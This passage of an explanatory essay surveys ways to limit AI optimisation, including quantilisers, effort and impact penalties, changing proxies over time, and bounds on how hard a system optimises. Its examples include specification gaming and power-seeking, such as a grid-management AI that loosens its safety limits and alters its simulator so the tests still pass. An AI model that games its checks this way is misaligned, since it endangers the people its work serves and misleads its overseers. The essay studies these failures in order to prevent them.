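Philosophers have found a similar gap in satisficing as a moral theory. In the 1980s, Michael Slote defended the view that an act can be right if its results are good enough, even when a better act was available. Critics such as Ben Bradley replied that this lets people prevent good things from happening for no reason. Suppose ten people are trapped and saving eight counts as good enough. A rescuer has two equally easy buttons to press, one that frees all ten and one that frees eight. The theory allows her to press either, though it's hard to see what could excuse leaving two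 people behind.

Weber's ratio rule never permits a worse option when a better one is no more burdensome. A designer could copy this by letting a machine fall short of the best result only when doing better would be more burdensome. A scheduler built this way would have to choose a plan that leaves 6 units of slack over an otherwise equal plan that leaves none, but only if its designer had programmed it to count slack as good. Otherwise it would treat the two plans as equal.

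### Sampling from what people ordinarily do

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a "quantilizer". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts from a list of possible actions, weighted for example by how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and chooses from those at random, using the same weights. With *q* at 1 it imitates people, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser that considers only things people might do.

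Taylor proved a limit on the harm such a machine can be expected to do, and the argument is short. Let *γ(a)* be the ordinary chance of action *a*, and let *c(a)* be the harm it does that the score leaves out, which can't be negative. The actions in the top fraction have a total weight of *q*, so restricting the choice to them divides each weight by *q*. Every action therefore satisfies

*P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q*

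where *P(a)* is the chance that the quantiliser takes it. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all the actions gives

*expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm*

A machine that samples from the top 10 per cent of actions does at most ten times the ordinary harm, and one that samples from the top 1 per cent does at most a hundred times. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why.

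No other method can guarantee the same limit on harm and get a higher expected score. If a machine made some action more than *1/q* times as likely as usual, and all the harm came from that action, it would exceed the limit. Every action therefore has a maximum probability. A quantiliser gets the highest expected score within these maximums by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

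In the daycare case, suppose ordinary rotas save between nothing and £1,000 a month, with every amount equally likely. One rota in 10,000 appears to save the most but would lose the owner her licence, at a cost of £500,000. The ordinary expected harm is therefore £50 a month.

| *q* | Average saving | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £500 | £50 | £450 |
| 0.32 | £840 | £156 | £684 |
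| 0.1 | £950 | £500 | £450 |
| 0.01 | £995 | £5,000 | −£4,005 |

A maximiser would choose the ruinous rota every time. The owner does best by sampling from about the top third of ordinary rotas. If she samples only from the top tenth, she gains no more than she would by imitating ordinary rotas. To work this out, though, she would need a fair estimate of the harm that ordinary rotas do.

A quantiliser is also less likely than a satisficer to hand its job to a maximiser. If one manager in 1,000 would hand the job over, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth of managers' choices will do so at most 1 per cent of the time. MIRI describes the machine as treating such delegation as bizarre. But if many people already hand their decisions to optimising software, such delegation is common and the limit gives much less protection.

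Much depends on the ordinary behaviour that the designer starts from. If one manager in a hundred breaks the staffing law to save money, a machine that picks from the top 1 per cent of managers' choices might break it every time. Choosing at random doesn't help by itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers in its analysis of power-seeking, using a version that gives every option equal weight. If 90 of the 100 best options involve taking control of more resources, a machine that picks evenly among them will do so 90 per cent of the time.

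Good effects that the score leaves out can also weaken the guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, separates what the designer wants into the score and a hidden part, and supposes that ordinary behaviour has an average hidden value of at least −*k*. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantiliser's true performance is at least its average score minus *k/q*. But if the hidden part can be as high as *c*, the guarantee drops by a further

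*c(1 − q)/q*

Suppose nine in ten ordinary rotas have a hidden benefit of £100 because parents get to talk to the carers, while the tenth leaves no time to talk and has a hidden cost of £900. The hidden effects average zero across ordinary rotas. But if the rotas that leave no time to talk are also the cheapest, they could make up the entire top tenth, and every rota the machine chose would have a hidden cost of £900. Carey shows that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation comes with a guarantee.

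A series of choices is riskier than a single one. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and at each step an ordinary person has a one in ten chance of taking the harmful action. That person would complete the plan by accident about once in ten billion tries. A machine that uses the top tenth of actions separately at each step could complete it every time. If the machine chose among whole plans instead, the chance would be at most one in a billion, but the machine would have to compare an enormous number of plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of decisions with many steps, and gives a reasonably fast algorithm. It assumes that costs at different steps are independent, which would not be true of a ten-step plan like this one.

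Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple video games, comparing them with programs that maximised a flawed score and programs that imitated human players. In one game, a car had to get out of a valley, but the score rewarded it for being further to the right. In another, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximising program learned to fall over. The third was pinball, where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

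The quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three games. The strictest quantiliser did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. These results are some evidence that staying near human behaviour prevents the worst failures, but weaker evidence that selecting the top fraction adds much to imitation.

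A rough quantiliser is easy to build from a model that already imitates people well. One comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing *N* actions from the model and taking the best, which makes no action more than *N* times as likely as before. The same comment notes that developers who train language models on human feedback often add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. That penalty limits the average change but doesn't strictly cap how much more likely any one action can become. A tiny *q* also requires many draws, about a billion if *q* is one in a billion. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than a practical one, and a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantiliser an open problem.

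The same reply compares quantilisers with risk-averse AIs, which still maximise expected utility but value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. A machine whose utility is the square root of its resources would prefer a certain 100 units to a 1 per cent chance of 250,000, because the first has an expected utility of 10 and the second only 5. Such a machine has less reason to gamble on seizing control, though it may still take all the slack it can get safely.

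### Penalties for effort and for change

*Laziness in AI*, another LessWrong post, argues that a liking for comfort and a fear of hard work keep most people from trying to take over the world. It proposes giving an AI the same reluctance. At any moment, half of the AI's remaining utility would depend on not working above a set level in the next hour. An AI that stayed below that level would secure 50 per cent of its utility by the end of the first hour, 75 per cent by the second and 87.5 per cent by the third.

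These shares add up to 100 per cent, so as described, the AI could get arbitrarily close to a perfect score by taking it easy forever, without answering any questions. A designer would have to reserve some of the utility for useful work. A reader suggested a simpler version, in which the AI estimates how much energy each plan would take and rejects those that would take a lot. An AI whose goal is to see smiles might then say something friendly to people instead of wiring up their faces. Penalising the computation used for planning could also favour simple plans, which would be easier for people to understand.

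Another reader listed three problems. Training might produce an AI that doesn't try to avoid the penalty its designers included. A lazy AI couldn't do anything very complex or clever. And small chances of harm add up. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the next step in a ten-step harmful project, the AI will finish the project after about 10,000 actions on average.

An effort penalty also does little to protect slack, because it only saves the machine's own effort. The scheduler uses about as much electricity to fill the carers' free hours as to leave them free. It might even save some by giving the carers work it would otherwise do itself. A lazy machine is very efficient if energy is the input. The length penalty on reasoning models is an effort penalty of this kind.

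Impact penalties apply to changes in the world instead. Armstrong and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein propose comparing the world as it would probably be with the AI to the world as it would be without it, and penalising the difference. If the scheduler at the daycare centre loses half a point for every unit of slack it removes, it will stop at 4.47 units, as it did when the owner counted slack at half its value. But the designer of a general impact penalty hopes to get this result without naming slack.

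Such a penalty protects whatever already exists. In Boston, it would have protected family routines, but also a schedule that gave Black and Latino pupils more than their share of early starts. An owner who wanted to give her carers more free time would face the same penalty as one who wanted to give them less.

### Changing the target along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied an extreme version of this idea, in which the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the listed attributes correctly. But the gain may be small. The daycare centre started with 4 units of output and 9 of slack, so with slack fixed at 9, the scheduler can only use up the centre's idle resources. It reaches 13.36, as it did with the floor of 9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that it's hard to keep a robot from affecting a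 large set of unlisted attributes.

Their other remedy is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help under worst-case assumptions about the robot, because it might destroy a huge amount of slack for a tiny gain in output before anyone can react. The only safe instruction is then to switch it off at once. The remedy works only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it removes slack only when it has to in order to increase the proxy.

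With an efficient robot, the person should include in the proxy whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource. At the centre's starting point, output adds 1/8 per unit and slack adds 1/18, so the owner should ask for output. Suppose she checks each time the scheduler has raised its target by one unit. The total rises from 13 to 13.66, 14 and 14.14, then falls to 14 when output reaches 8. Slack is now scarcer, so she switches to asking for slack, and the total then stays between 14 and 14.14. If she had waited until output had risen by six units, there would have been no slack left.

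Combining the two remedies works even better. At each step, the person lets the robot trade the attribute that adds the most value against the one that adds the least, holding everything else fixed. The content recommender started with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. Trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5 and raises the total to 18. Trading engagement against wellbeing then brings those two to 5 and raises the total to 20, the highest possible. Maximising revenue and engagement from the start gave 14.14.

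Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure reaches the best state under fairly standard assumptions, such as diminishing returns. The person never has to give the robot a complete objective, but still has to know which attributes matter most at each step, and working that out may take most of the effort. The robot also mustn't change the world faster than people can respond, or interfere with their ability to change its instructions.

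### Limiting how hard a machine optimises

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that an objective that is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes, not actions, is dangerous to give to a sufficiently capable system, even if the objective is fairly detailed. In one of their examples, an AI runs the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The AI loosens the limits to avoid shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This removes the grid's safety margin and makes a serious blackout much more likely.

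Their model compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts without any information will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the whole world. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold *v*, set between the values of these two cases. They then ask how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain to keep the result above *v*. Their answer is at least

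*(1/p) × [v log(v/ε) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]*

bits, with logarithms to base 2. Here *ε* is slightly more than the average value of pursuing a random goal, and *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the system might face, that it could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. If *p* is small, the objective has to cover a huge number of outcomes, since most of the good ones will turn out to be unattainable.

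With *v* at 0.5 and *ε* at 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone apps. If *p* is one in a billion billion, it needs about 290 million gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think a realistic objective for a coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, based on the assumption that describing a single outcome takes terabytes. But if many outcomes are safe, picking out one of them should take fewer bits than describing it fully, so their estimate may be much too high.

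The result also assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so the system can't infer the value of one from the value of another. A second theorem allows the system to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. The paper argues that this may not help much, because a whole group can be as hard to reach as a single outcome. Real preferences are surely more orderly than this. Someone who doesn't want a blackout on Monday probably doesn't want one on Tuesday, or in another city. So the theorem shows how a fixed objective could fail but not how likely this is in practice.

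They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the system chooses a mixture of policies, *P*, to maximise

*λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P, P₀)*

where *P₀* is an even mixture of the best policies anyone could choose without information, and *D* measures how far *P* departs from it. (A policy is a complete plan for how to act.) A small *λ* keeps the system close to *P₀*, and a large one lets it optimise harder. However little information the designer provides, there is some proxy and some *λ* that do better than any uninformed policy. The only further condition is that some of the policies in *P₀* might turn out to be better than others. A weak hint about which ones can then be useful, if the system doesn't take it too seriously.

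The daycare rotas follow the same pattern, since the owner did better by choosing from the top third than by imitating ordinary rotas or choosing only from the very best. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right *λ*, and a designer who sets it too high may learn this only after it has done damage. Marklund and colleagues note that developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by penalising departures from an earlier model or by stopping training early. They would prefer a method that sacrifices less value, and suggest letting the system keep learning what people want by using their feedback, asking them questions and observing.

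### Restraint among competitors

Nearly all these designs give up some of the score to protect what it leaves out, and competitors may not do the same. The owner who samples from the top third of rotas saves £840 a month on average. A rival that always takes the cheapest rota saves £1,000 in any month when the ruinous one isn't available, and can use the extra £160 to lower its fees. If the rival eventually loses its licence, the careful centre may already have closed by then. If the harm falls on the children instead, the rival may never face any consequences.

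The disadvantage could be much greater for more capable systems. Marklund and colleagues point out that the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. A system that stays close to what people already do gives up much of that promise, so its owner will be tempted to loosen the limits a little whenever a competitor gets ahead.

Competitors could agree to use restrained systems, but they would need a way to check on one another. An inspector can enforce a minimum staffing level by counting the carers in a room. It would be much harder to tell from a single rota whether the software had picked it at random from the top third of the options or searched for the cheapest one it could find.
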